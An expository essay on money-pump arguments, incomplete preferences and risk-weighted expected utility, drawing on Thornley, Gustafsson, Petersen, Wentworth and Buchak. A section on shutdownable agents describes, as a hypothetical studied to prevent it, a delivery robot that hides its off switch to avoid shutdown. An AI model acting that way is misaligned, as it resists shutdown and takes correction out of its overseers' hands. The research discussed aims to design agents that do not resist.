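The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a test for an illness is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor scores 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. If she follows the test, she averages 0.8 with ill patients and 0.8 with healthy ones. If she does the opposite, she averages 0.2 with both, so following the test dominates that policy. If she treats everyone, she averages 1 with ill patients and 0 with healthy ones. No policy dominates treating everyone, and it is the best policy for a doctor who thinks her patient is 90% likely to be ill.

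The theorem generalizes this link between being undominated and being best for some probabilities, but it assumes that the outcomes already have scores. If the doctor can't rank a longer life in pain against a shorter life without pain, she has no scores to average, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

Thornley also finds gaps in Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claimed to derive expected utility from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities". Omohundro overlooked continuity, and he also overlooked completeness, so he assumed that preferences without cycles must form a single ranking. Thornley thinks the claim about sure losses is false as well as unproved, because an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by following a simple rule about options it has already turned down.

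### The replies

Many commenters objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because some ways of choosing a winner fall outside the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems.

This part of the dispute is about the meaning of "coherence theorem." Thornley meant a theorem stating that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. His critics applied the term to any theorem that derives a property of agents from principles of consistency. He agrees that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a theorem, and his critics can agree that it doesn't refer to losses.

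The commenter who made the comparison with voting also said that hardly anyone held the view Thornley was attacking, since a powerful AI could obviously violate an axiom in some trivial case that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He used the three-cent cycle to establish transitivity. For completeness, he proposed that whenever the agent can't compare two goods, the trader swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. The rest of the proof would come from the complete class theorem.

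Thornley answered that the cycle rules out only cyclic preferences, and transitivity requires more. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Another commenter then described a money pump for this agent. If it chooses freely between A and C, it will sometimes take C. The trader can then sell it B for a cent and A for another cent, so it ends up with A but two cents poorer than if it had taken A at the start.

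Thornley pointed out that an agent that knew about these offers in advance would take A immediately. But he had become less sure that we should assume advanced AI systems know their future offers. If they don't, he thought, we may have some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive. This concession matters because hardly anyone knows all their future offers in advance. It does less to support completeness, since an agent with complete preferences can also lose out if it is wrong about what comes next. It might turn down A because it expects a better offer, and then find that the best remaining option is slightly worse than A.

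### Gustafsson's fuller case

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms more carefully. He argues against cyclic preferences and then for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, in that order. He aims to show that rational agents must satisfy the axioms, not that AI systems will.

He agrees that an agent with foresight can escape the three-cent pump. If the woman with the pizza knows all three offers in advance, she can see that accepting the mushroom would lead her to trade it for the pineapple she started with. She prefers onion to pineapple, so she trades for the onion and refuses the mushroom. She has paid a cent for a slice she likes better than the one she had, and nobody has exploited her.

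Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. She still starts with mushroom, and she knows that the trader will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the mushroom and pay a cent.
2. Swap the mushroom for onion.
3. Swap the mushroom for pineapple.

If she reached the last offer, she would take the pineapple. Refusing the onion at the second offer would therefore leave her with pineapple, and since she prefers onion, she would accept it. So refusing the first offer would leave her with onion. She prefers mushroom to onion by at least a cent, so she pays the cent. She could have kept the mushroom for free by refusing all three offers, but she foresees that she wouldn't refuse the later ones.

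This argument depends on several principles. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. Another is that preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the agent is to face a money pump. Gustafsson thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on whether she is lucky enough never to meet the trader.

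The most disputed principle is decision-tree separability, which holds that what is rational to choose at any point doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that can no longer be reached. Without it, the woman could plan at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to her plan. But if the principle is true, her plan is irrelevant by the time she can have pineapple, because she prefers pineapple to mushroom and those are her only remaining options.

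Gustafsson calls sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice. He distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. If she refuses the pineapple while preferring it all things considered, he thinks she is acting irrationally. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants the pineapple, she avoids exploitation, but only because her preferences are no longer cyclic. He counts that as a success for the argument, since he called her original preferences irrational.

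Separability is plausible as a norm because it tells people to ignore sunk costs, but it is much less plausible as a prediction of how machines will behave. Thornley points out that the argument about AI needs advanced systems to follow separability, and a system that takes into account the options it has already turned down would not. Developers could easily build such a system, whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

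Gustafsson also shows how to pump preferences that violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker who can taste two extra lumps of sugar but not one stops minding how much sugar she has and cares only about taste. She is then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she still prefers three to one. Now offer her three gambles, with the number of lumps depending on which of three possible events occurs:

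| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Y | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Z | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

She doesn't care whether she has X or Y if event 1 or event 2 occurs, but if event 3 occurs, X gives her three lumps and Y only one. So she should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, so the trader can exploit her with the three rearranged offers.

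Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs both assume completeness, so they fail if his case for completeness does. His money pumps against cyclic preferences, and against agents who reverse a preference between two options when the same third option is mixed into both, don't need that assumption. When an agent violates only continuity, as in the ticket example, an exploiter can make a loss almost certain but not certain.

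### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even if every violation of the axioms exposed an agent to a possible loss, developers might not find it worth removing them all. Bales (2023) examines whether they would in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* He thinks the argument fails for the continuity axiom, but that its defenders could drop this axiom or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works for the purpose of modeling AI.

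Bales mainly doubts that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent may have more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He offers both points as suggestive, not decisive.

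Immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. To use a pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods involved. Most real exploitation works through threats, false information or superior knowledge, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect a system from those.

Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Work spent on making a system's preferences consistent could have gone into making it better at, say, finance. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes an unmanageable amount of computation unless the system describes the world coarsely, though it could approximate the result. An AI system that designs its successor may also have a reason to keep its own cyclic preferences in the new system. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which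 the designer would see as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He still argues that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be. The push should be strongest in situations they often meet, and where exploitation is a serious risk. It could also be strong without an exploiter, as in the hospital example. A system that spent a large budget at inconsistent rates would save fewer people every day, and its developers could measure the shortfall. Inconsistent preferences about things the system never trades would not affect its performance, so training would do little to remove them.

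He also questions how informative the conclusion would be, because with enough freedom in describing outcomes, any behavior fits some utility function. In his comments, Thornley makes a related point using the example of an AI that keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the AI cares about flavors, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it is getting what it wants. To predict whether it will stop, we already need to know what it cares about.

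## Incomplete preferences without exploitation

Much of the rest of Gustafsson's argument depends on his case for completeness, which uses a weaker money pump than the one that cost the woman with the pizza three cents. It is weaker because she wanted every trade she made, whereas an agent with a preferential gap merely has no objection to the trades it is offered.

### Two swaps

Sartre's student prefers the better post with the Free French to the ordinary one, but he has no preference between staying with his mother and either post. Suppose he holds the better post, and a recruiter makes him two offers.

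1. He can give up the post and stay at home. He has no preference either way, and he accepts.
2. A week later, he can leave home for the ordinary post. Again he has no preference, and he accepts.

He ends up with the ordinary post when he could have kept the better one. Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997.

Further offers could leave him even worse off. On his mother-first and war-first functions, the better post scores 6 and 8, staying scores 8 and 4, and the ordinary post scores 5 and 7. The recruiter could next offer him a less comfortable life at home (7 and 3), and then a worse post (4 and 6). He can't rank any of these offers against the option he holds at the time, but if he accepts them all, he finishes 2 points lower on both functions than he started.

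His preferences allow all these swaps but don't require any of them. If he tossed a coin over each of the first two offers, he would accept both only one time in four.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that an agent can avoid exploitation by never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the student can still give up the better post and go home. When the ordinary post comes up, he refuses it because he likes it less than the post he gave up. He stays at home, which he doesn't consider worse than the better post. The rule doesn't make him act against a preference, since he never preferred the ordinary post to staying.

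Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turns down A to choose between B and C later. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned A down.

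The rule depends only on past choices, so it doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose the student holds the ordinary post and knows that the recruiter will offer the better one only to men who first go home. If he keeps the ordinary post, he misses a sure gain without breaking the rule.

Thornley later proposed a broader version, the Caprice Rule, which covers both cases. An agent must not follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It may follow any other sequence. Under this rule, the student may go home and stay there, or go home and take the better post, but he may not keep the ordinary one.

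### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by the economist Sami Petersen, formalizes the idea. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it chooses arbitrarily. The student who makes both swaps is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

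Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent at each point first discards the plans that its preferences rule out, then any remaining plan that was worse than another it could have followed earlier. When the recruiter offers the ordinary post, both staying and leaving survive the first step, but leaving fails the second because the student could have kept the better post.

The first part comes from the philosopher Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, is indifferent between salad and bread, and can't compare soup with bread. A weaker rule would let her choose bread, since she prefers neither alternative to it. Bradley's rule leaves only soup, because bread is exactly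 as good as the eliminated salad.

Her preferences violate transitivity, but the theorems allow that. They require only a weaker condition from the economist Kotaro Suzumura: if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last must not be better than the first.

Petersen's result depends on how the agent plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that each seem fine but together serve a person badly. Theories of choice over time differ on how to handle such problems.

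| Theory | How the agent chooses | What Petersen shows for incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Looks only at the current options | If outcomes are certain, nobody can force it into a sure loss, but it may still pick its way into one |
| Naive | Picks the best plan now, and reconsiders at each step | With his rule, it is opportunistic if the chances of events don't depend on its later plans |
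| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backward | With his rule, it is opportunistic even if the chances do depend on its later plans |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and sticks to it | It is opportunistic by construction |

Sophisticated choice goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, notes that researchers usually interpret it as a game between one person's successive selves. Petersen proves that sophisticated agents with gaps in their preferences can still miss out if they use only the first part of his rule.

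The theorems assume that the agent's preferences don't change along the way and that it has a precise probability for each event. Petersen lists a paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

### Should the past matter?

The rule conflicts with decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's principle that what is rational now doesn't depend on branches the agent can no longer reach. For example, two students at home may each have an offer of the ordinary post. One gave up the better post last week, and the other never had the chance to take it. The rule forbids only the first student to accept the ordinary post, although both now have the same options and preferences. If separability is true, the first student may accept it too, and he can then take a sure loss without making a mistake at any step. A defender of completeness can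 blame the loss on the student's incomplete preferences.

Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in 1990. On the philosopher David Gauthier's version, an agent keeps to its plan even when it would now prefer to deviate. This makes resolute choice hard to accept for the woman with the pizza, who would have to refuse pineapple while preferring it to what she has. The student is in a much easier position because he has no preference between staying and the ordinary post. He has to choose somehow, and consulting his past is no worse than tossing a coin. Even if separability is true and he may choose either, he can still make a habit of staying.

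In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. He argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, and that the link between preferring an option and being rationally permitted to choose it is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

### Does the rule fill in the gaps?

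Once the student has given up the better post, he will always choose home over the ordinary post, just as if he preferred it. Each option he turns down may settle further comparisons in this way. A commenter suggested to Thornley that an agent following his rule is slowly completing its preferences. Thornley granted that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen.

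Petersen calls this worry trammelling, and his answer depends on what the agent can foresee. If the student knows about both offers from the start, he chooses between whole plans, and no acceptable plan ends with the ordinary post. Staying and keeping the better post are both open to him until he picks. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. We can predict where the mule will end up once it starts walking, but its choice was still arbitrary.

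Unforeseen offers are harder to deal with. If the student thought his choice between the better post and home was final, and the recruiter then surprised him with the ordinary post, an extended version of the rule would make him refuse it. He would then act as if he had a preference he doesn't have. Petersen proves that this effect is limited when the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises the agent meets, its choice between the best options of the different classes stays open.

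Sartre's student doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because his options don't sort into such classes. A post that scored 9 and 11 would be better than both the ordinary post and staying, so it would have to be in the same class as each of them. But he can't compare those two with each other. The assumptions also fail for anyone who would find a hard choice easy if one option improved enough. They fit an artificial agent whose designers separated the classes on purpose better than they fit most people.

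### A contract to complete preferences

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it removes those gaps. They model the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example, the two of them are the committee, choosing a pizza from five toppings, three of which are enough to show the problem.

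| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. It has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and then get one offer, which is pepperoni 60% of the time, anchovy 20% of the time, and otherwise nothing useful. Before they know what they will start with, they can sign a contract to give up their vetoes. If both give them up completely, David loses, because they would trade anchovy for pepperoni too often. So John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third.

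| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| John does; David does one time in three | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

In the last row, anchovy is as likely as it was without a contract, and 10% of the probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, so both members gain. Wentworth and Lorell think that a randomization like this exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. John's concession makes the third option more common and David's makes it less common, so some mixture of the two leaves its frequency unchanged. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and will keep doing so until it maximizes a utility function.

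They acknowledge gaps in the argument. The members have to agree about which offers are likely, and they plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. One commenter added that the argument needs reversible trades and repeated opportunities to make them. A hospital's budget comes closer to meeting these conditions than the student's decision does.

Thornley replied in the comments that the gain comes from the veto, not from the gaps. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule would compare whole plans and could adopt the plan in the last row without any contract. Wentworth answered that real agents don't know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley said the agent can attach probabilities to future offers, as we did with the pizza, and still avoid any plan that is worse than another. If it doesn't anticipate an offer, it won't notice what it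 missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

This leaves the possibility that something other than the agent completes its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution, or the training process of a neural network, any of which might shape a short-sighted agent in advance. Thornley accepted that training could make complete preferences hard to avoid. But he showed that completing them doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted student faces one of two situations, each with a probability of one half. In one, going home would later bring him an offer of the better post, so taking the ordinary post is a mistake. In the other, taking the ordinary post would later let him return home with a neighbor's help, so staying at home now is a mistake. If he takes the post with probability p, his chance of a mistake is

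0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the situations have probabilities of 60% and 40%, always going home reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%, but he needs foresight to reduce it further.

Wentworth still has a point, because an agent that follows the Caprice Rule can behave as if it were maximizing a single utility function. In the pizza example, if we count David's utility twice and John's once, anchovy scores 7, pepperoni 7 and mushroom 4, and the plan in the last row maximizes this score. More generally, if an agent has finitely many utility functions and plans and can randomize, every plan that the Caprice Rule allows maximizes some weighted sum of the functions. Commenting on Petersen's post, Wentworth similarly objected that an agent using Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent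 might pick another plan if it faced the same options again, so a utility function inferred from its first choice could wrongly predict its second.

### Yudkowsky and the rock

When Thornley first cited his rule in the comments on his own post, Yudkowsky objected that what matters is whether an agent's strategy is dominated, not whether a utility function can represent it. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock and saying that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. He wanted to know what a powerful agent with incomplete preferences would do in a few situations, and how its behavior could be incoherent without being dominated.

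Thornley answered that a rock can be considered indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. He then described an agent with a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and a slightly worse version of A, but he didn't describe a series of choices.

The student's choices are an example. He always picks the better post over the ordinary one, but when he chooses between either post and home, he sometimes picks the post and sometimes home. As in the small-improvement argument, no utility function over these three outcomes fits his choices. Yet if he follows the rule, he never ends up with the ordinary post when he could have had the better one.

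Yudkowsky could still doubt that this makes much difference in practice. Another commenter thought that an agent with a single gap would differ only slightly from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed but said that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently.

### Agents that do not resist being switched off

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the problem of building useful AI agents that don't resist being switched off. Suppose a delivery robot with complete preferences prefers more deliveries to fewer, and is indifferent between shutdown at noon and shutdown at six if the number of deliveries is the same. It then prefers four deliveries and shutdown at six to three deliveries and shutdown at noon, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off at noon.

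Thornley proposes giving such an agent preferences only between outcomes with the same shutdown time. The robot would rather make four deliveries than three before a noon shutdown, but has no preference between any outcome that ends at noon and any that ends at six. It also needs a principle for choices under uncertainty, which is roughly to compare its options separately for each possible shutdown time and ignore how likely each time is.

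Suppose the robot could hide its off switch, which would take as long as one delivery.

| Shutdown time | Leave the switch alone | Hide the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 3 deliveries, 90% likely | 2 deliveries, 10% likely |
| Six o'clock | 6 deliveries, 10% likely | 5 deliveries, 90% likely |

A robot that maximizes expected deliveries hides the switch, because it then makes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 deliveries on average, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 if it doesn't. Thornley's robot leaves the switch alone, because hiding it means one fewer delivery whether the shutdown comes at noon or at six.

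The shutdown times form the kind of separate classes that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires. Wentworth worried that the gaps could still close in another way. If the robot is like a committee in which one member wants the switch pressed and another doesn't, the two could agree to press it in some cases and block it in others. Petersen accepted that such deals would be the main obstacle for an agent built out of subagents, but said a single agent with incomplete preferences needn't work that way. Another commenter replied that a single agent could notice the same opportunity and make the same trades with itself.

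Thornley and colleagues tested part of the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs at random. The experiment shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choices in a very simple setting, but not that a capable system would refrain from interfering with its off switch.

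In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length will, under some further conditions, maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Benavoli and colleagues would give obedience to a stop instruction lexical priority, but Thornley doesn't give the agent any desire to obey. The agent still has a utility function for what it achieves, but no preference about when it is switched off.

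## Attitudes to risk and the independence axiom

An agent that cares about how widely a gamble's outcomes vary, and not only about their average, can rank every pair of options and still have no utility function. Many people's responses to Maurice Allais's gambles suggest that they care about this variation. We can set up his gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

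| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% chance | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble, but prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes the reasoning of a man named Maurice. The mixed gamble could leave him with nothing when he could have had a million for certain, and the chance of $5 million doesn't make up for that. In the second choice, he will probably get nothing either way, so he accepts slightly worse odds for a much bigger prize.

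Tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes within a pair, and tickets 1–11 offer the same choice in both pairs. Independence therefore requires him to go for the $5 million in both pairs or in neither, just as the tea drinker should ignore the hot water.

No utility function fits his choices. If he prefers the sure million to the mixed gamble, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

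Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0). If he prefers the 10% chance to the 11% chance, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0).

Subtracting 0.89u($0) leaves 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m), which contradicts the earlier result.

### Two kinds of caution

Expected utility theory allows some caution about money. Buchak imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, and Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Both would rather have $50 than a coin toss between $0 and $100. The theory can explain these choices only by giving the second $50 less utility than the first, which is accurate for Alice but not for Bob.

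The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this way of explaining caution also makes bad predictions, which is a problem even for someone who treats utility as a mere summary of preferences and might not mind misdescribing Bob. Suppose a woman would turn down a coin toss that loses her $100 or wins her $110, however rich she is. If her utility function always flattens as she gets richer, she must also turn down a coin toss that loses her $1,000 or wins her any amount. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse a coin toss that loses them $1,000 or wins them a billion dollars.

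### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities, a risk function r, which measures how much weight an agent gives to a chance of doing better. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each improvement on it, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

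REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of its value, so a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to Bob.

Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and let r(p) = p². The value of the mixed gamble starts at 0, the utility of its worst outcome. The gamble has a 99% chance of paying at least $1 million, which adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and a 10% chance of paying $5 million, which adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01.

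| Gamble | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Risk-weighted expected utility yields Maurice's choices, while expected utility with the same numbers favors the riskier gamble both times. Under risk weighting, raising the chance of a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Economists developed similar formulas in the 1980s, and Buchak's version also covers gambles where the agent must supply her own probabilities. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's version further.

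Buchak's risk function describes how an agent weighs securing something moderately good against trying for something better, not how pessimistic he is. Bob knows the coin is fair and values each $50 equally, but Buchak holds that he must still decide how to make this tradeoff, and that rationality doesn't settle it any more than it settles what he should want. At one extreme, an agent considers only the worst outcome, as Rawls's choosers do when they don't know who they will be.

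Critics doubt that Buchak's theory explains Allais's choices once we describe the prizes fully. A million dollars isn't a final outcome, because a millionaire's life can still go badly. If someone who takes the sure million could still have one of the worst possible lives, the million guarantees less than it seems to. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg on how her theory handles these choices.

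### Can redescription rescue expected utility?

A defender of utility functions could say that winning nothing is worse for Maurice when he has just given up a sure million. Richard Pettigrew gives a general recipe for redescribing outcomes in this way, which Buchak examines in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The recipe treats the same prize from two different gambles as two outcomes. Each outcome's new utility is its contribution to the gamble's risk-weighted value, divided by the outcome's probability.

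In the mixed gamble, the recipe assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1.09 to winning $1 million and 0.2 to winning $5 million. Their expected value is 0.9901, as it should be, but $5 million now ranks below $1 million. Buchak's main objection is that even this ranking isn't stable. Adding 10 to every original utility changes none of the agent's preferences, but the recipe then assigns 19.9 to winning nothing, 11.99 to $1 million and 1.2 to $5 million, so winning nothing ranks highest. She concludes that the new numbers mix attitudes to outcomes with attitudes to risk and don't correspond to any recognizable feature of the agent's preferences.

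Pettigrew also argues that expected utilities are better estimates of what gambles will turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet pays 100 units on heads and another pays 100 on tails. An expected utility maximizer values each at 50, and her squared errors total 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 however the coin lands. An agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25, and her squared errors total 625 + 5,625 = 6,250. Buchak replies that the agent is ranking gambles, not guessing their payoffs. She concedes that we can then no longer see such an agent as trying to estimate values accurately in the ordinary sense.

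### Turning down free information

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that agents who violate Savage's version of independence can, over a series of choices, adopt a plan that is worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world.

Briggs's *Risk* includes a case of this form. Rhoda can take the mixed gamble with a bonus of 0.001, or hold the sure million and reconsider after learning whether the ticket is one of 1–11. The gamble with the bonus is worth 0.9911 to her, so she holds the million. If the ticket is one of 1–11, she can swap the million for ten chances in eleven of $5 million. That is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she swaps. Her plan therefore gives her the mixed gamble without the bonus, when she could have had the same gamble with it.

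If Rhoda foresees the swap, she takes the bonus at the start and loses nothing. But foresight causes a different problem. Suppose someone offers her the bonus together with the news about the ticket before she chooses between the sure million and the mixed gamble. She knows that if the ticket is one of 1–11, the news will lead her to choose the gamble, and that on any other ticket both options pay a million. Accepting the offer is therefore worth 0.9911 to her, so she refuses it. She could have had 1.001 for certain by accepting it and still choosing the million.

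A trader can use this as a money pump. Rhoda has the sure million, and he says he will reveal the ticket group and offer her the swap unless she pays him 0.005. She pays, because 0.995 is better than the 0.9901 she expects if he reveals it. She has paid for a million she could have kept for free by listening and refusing to swap. Like Gustafsson's rearranged offers, this pump works even though she knows the whole set-up in advance.

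Buchak agrees that Rhoda would be irrational to change her mind without foreseeing it, but defends two other ways she could plan. One is to be resolute, accepting the news and the bonus and keeping the million as planned. This is harder for her than for Sartre's student, because she has to refuse a gamble she now clearly prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximize expected utility must either choose inconsistently over time or base their choices on something besides consequences. A resolute Rhoda does the latter, because she bases her choice partly on an earlier plan.

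Buchak argues that if Rhoda instead treats her later choices as fixed, accepting the news and keeping the million isn't an option for her, because she can't choose the whole plan at any one time. Briggs replies that the plan is still available to her because she can take each step. Buchak compares the earlier and later Rhoda to two people who each do their best given what the other will do, and end up with a result that both like less than another possible result. That is unfortunate, but on the usual view neither of them is irrational. Buchak concedes that her theory doesn't allow people to treat their later choices as fixed and also hold that rationality applies to their lives as a whole. She thinks being resolute may be the better answer if a person is more unified than two strangers.

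This defense is less useful to a developer, who will judge a system by its results over a whole task and count the lost bonus no matter which step caused it. A system built to stick to its plans would avoid the loss.

Rhoda also can't always simplify a gamble as an expected utility maximizer can, by replacing part of it with a single number. If she replaces tickets 1–11 in the mixed gamble with their separate value of 1.65, the gamble seems to be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, so she would wrongly choose it over the sure million. Buchak shows that Rhoda can still evaluate a part separately if no outcome outside it ranks between outcomes inside it. Tickets 1–11 don't meet this condition, because they pay nothing or $5 million and the other tickets pay $1 million. Standard reinforcement learning relies on such replacements when it estimates the average reward that will follow an action,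 so a designer couldn't simply add a risk function to it.

### Whose caution should a machine follow?

Suppose an automated rescue center can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) thinks that many people would choose the first accident, although going to the second would save 1.5 people on average, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. Rhoda would also choose the first, since going to the second is worth only 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 to her.

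Now suppose a designer has to set a rule for a hundred such cases, with independent risks. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks the cautious rule is now unreasonable. Rhoda would agree again if she applied her risk function to the total number of people saved, because the bold rule is then worth about 141.5 to her. So a risk function doesn't determine how cautious a machine should be unless we also say whether the function applies to each choice or to all of them together.

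When a machine decides on someone's behalf, it may be unclear whose behalf that is. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine could stand in for the individual user, who faces one choice, or for designers and regulators, who control thousands. Designers usually build systems to maximize the average of some performance measure, which makes the systems risk-neutral about that measure. In Thoma's view, designers who do this have tacitly adopted their own perspective rather than the user's.

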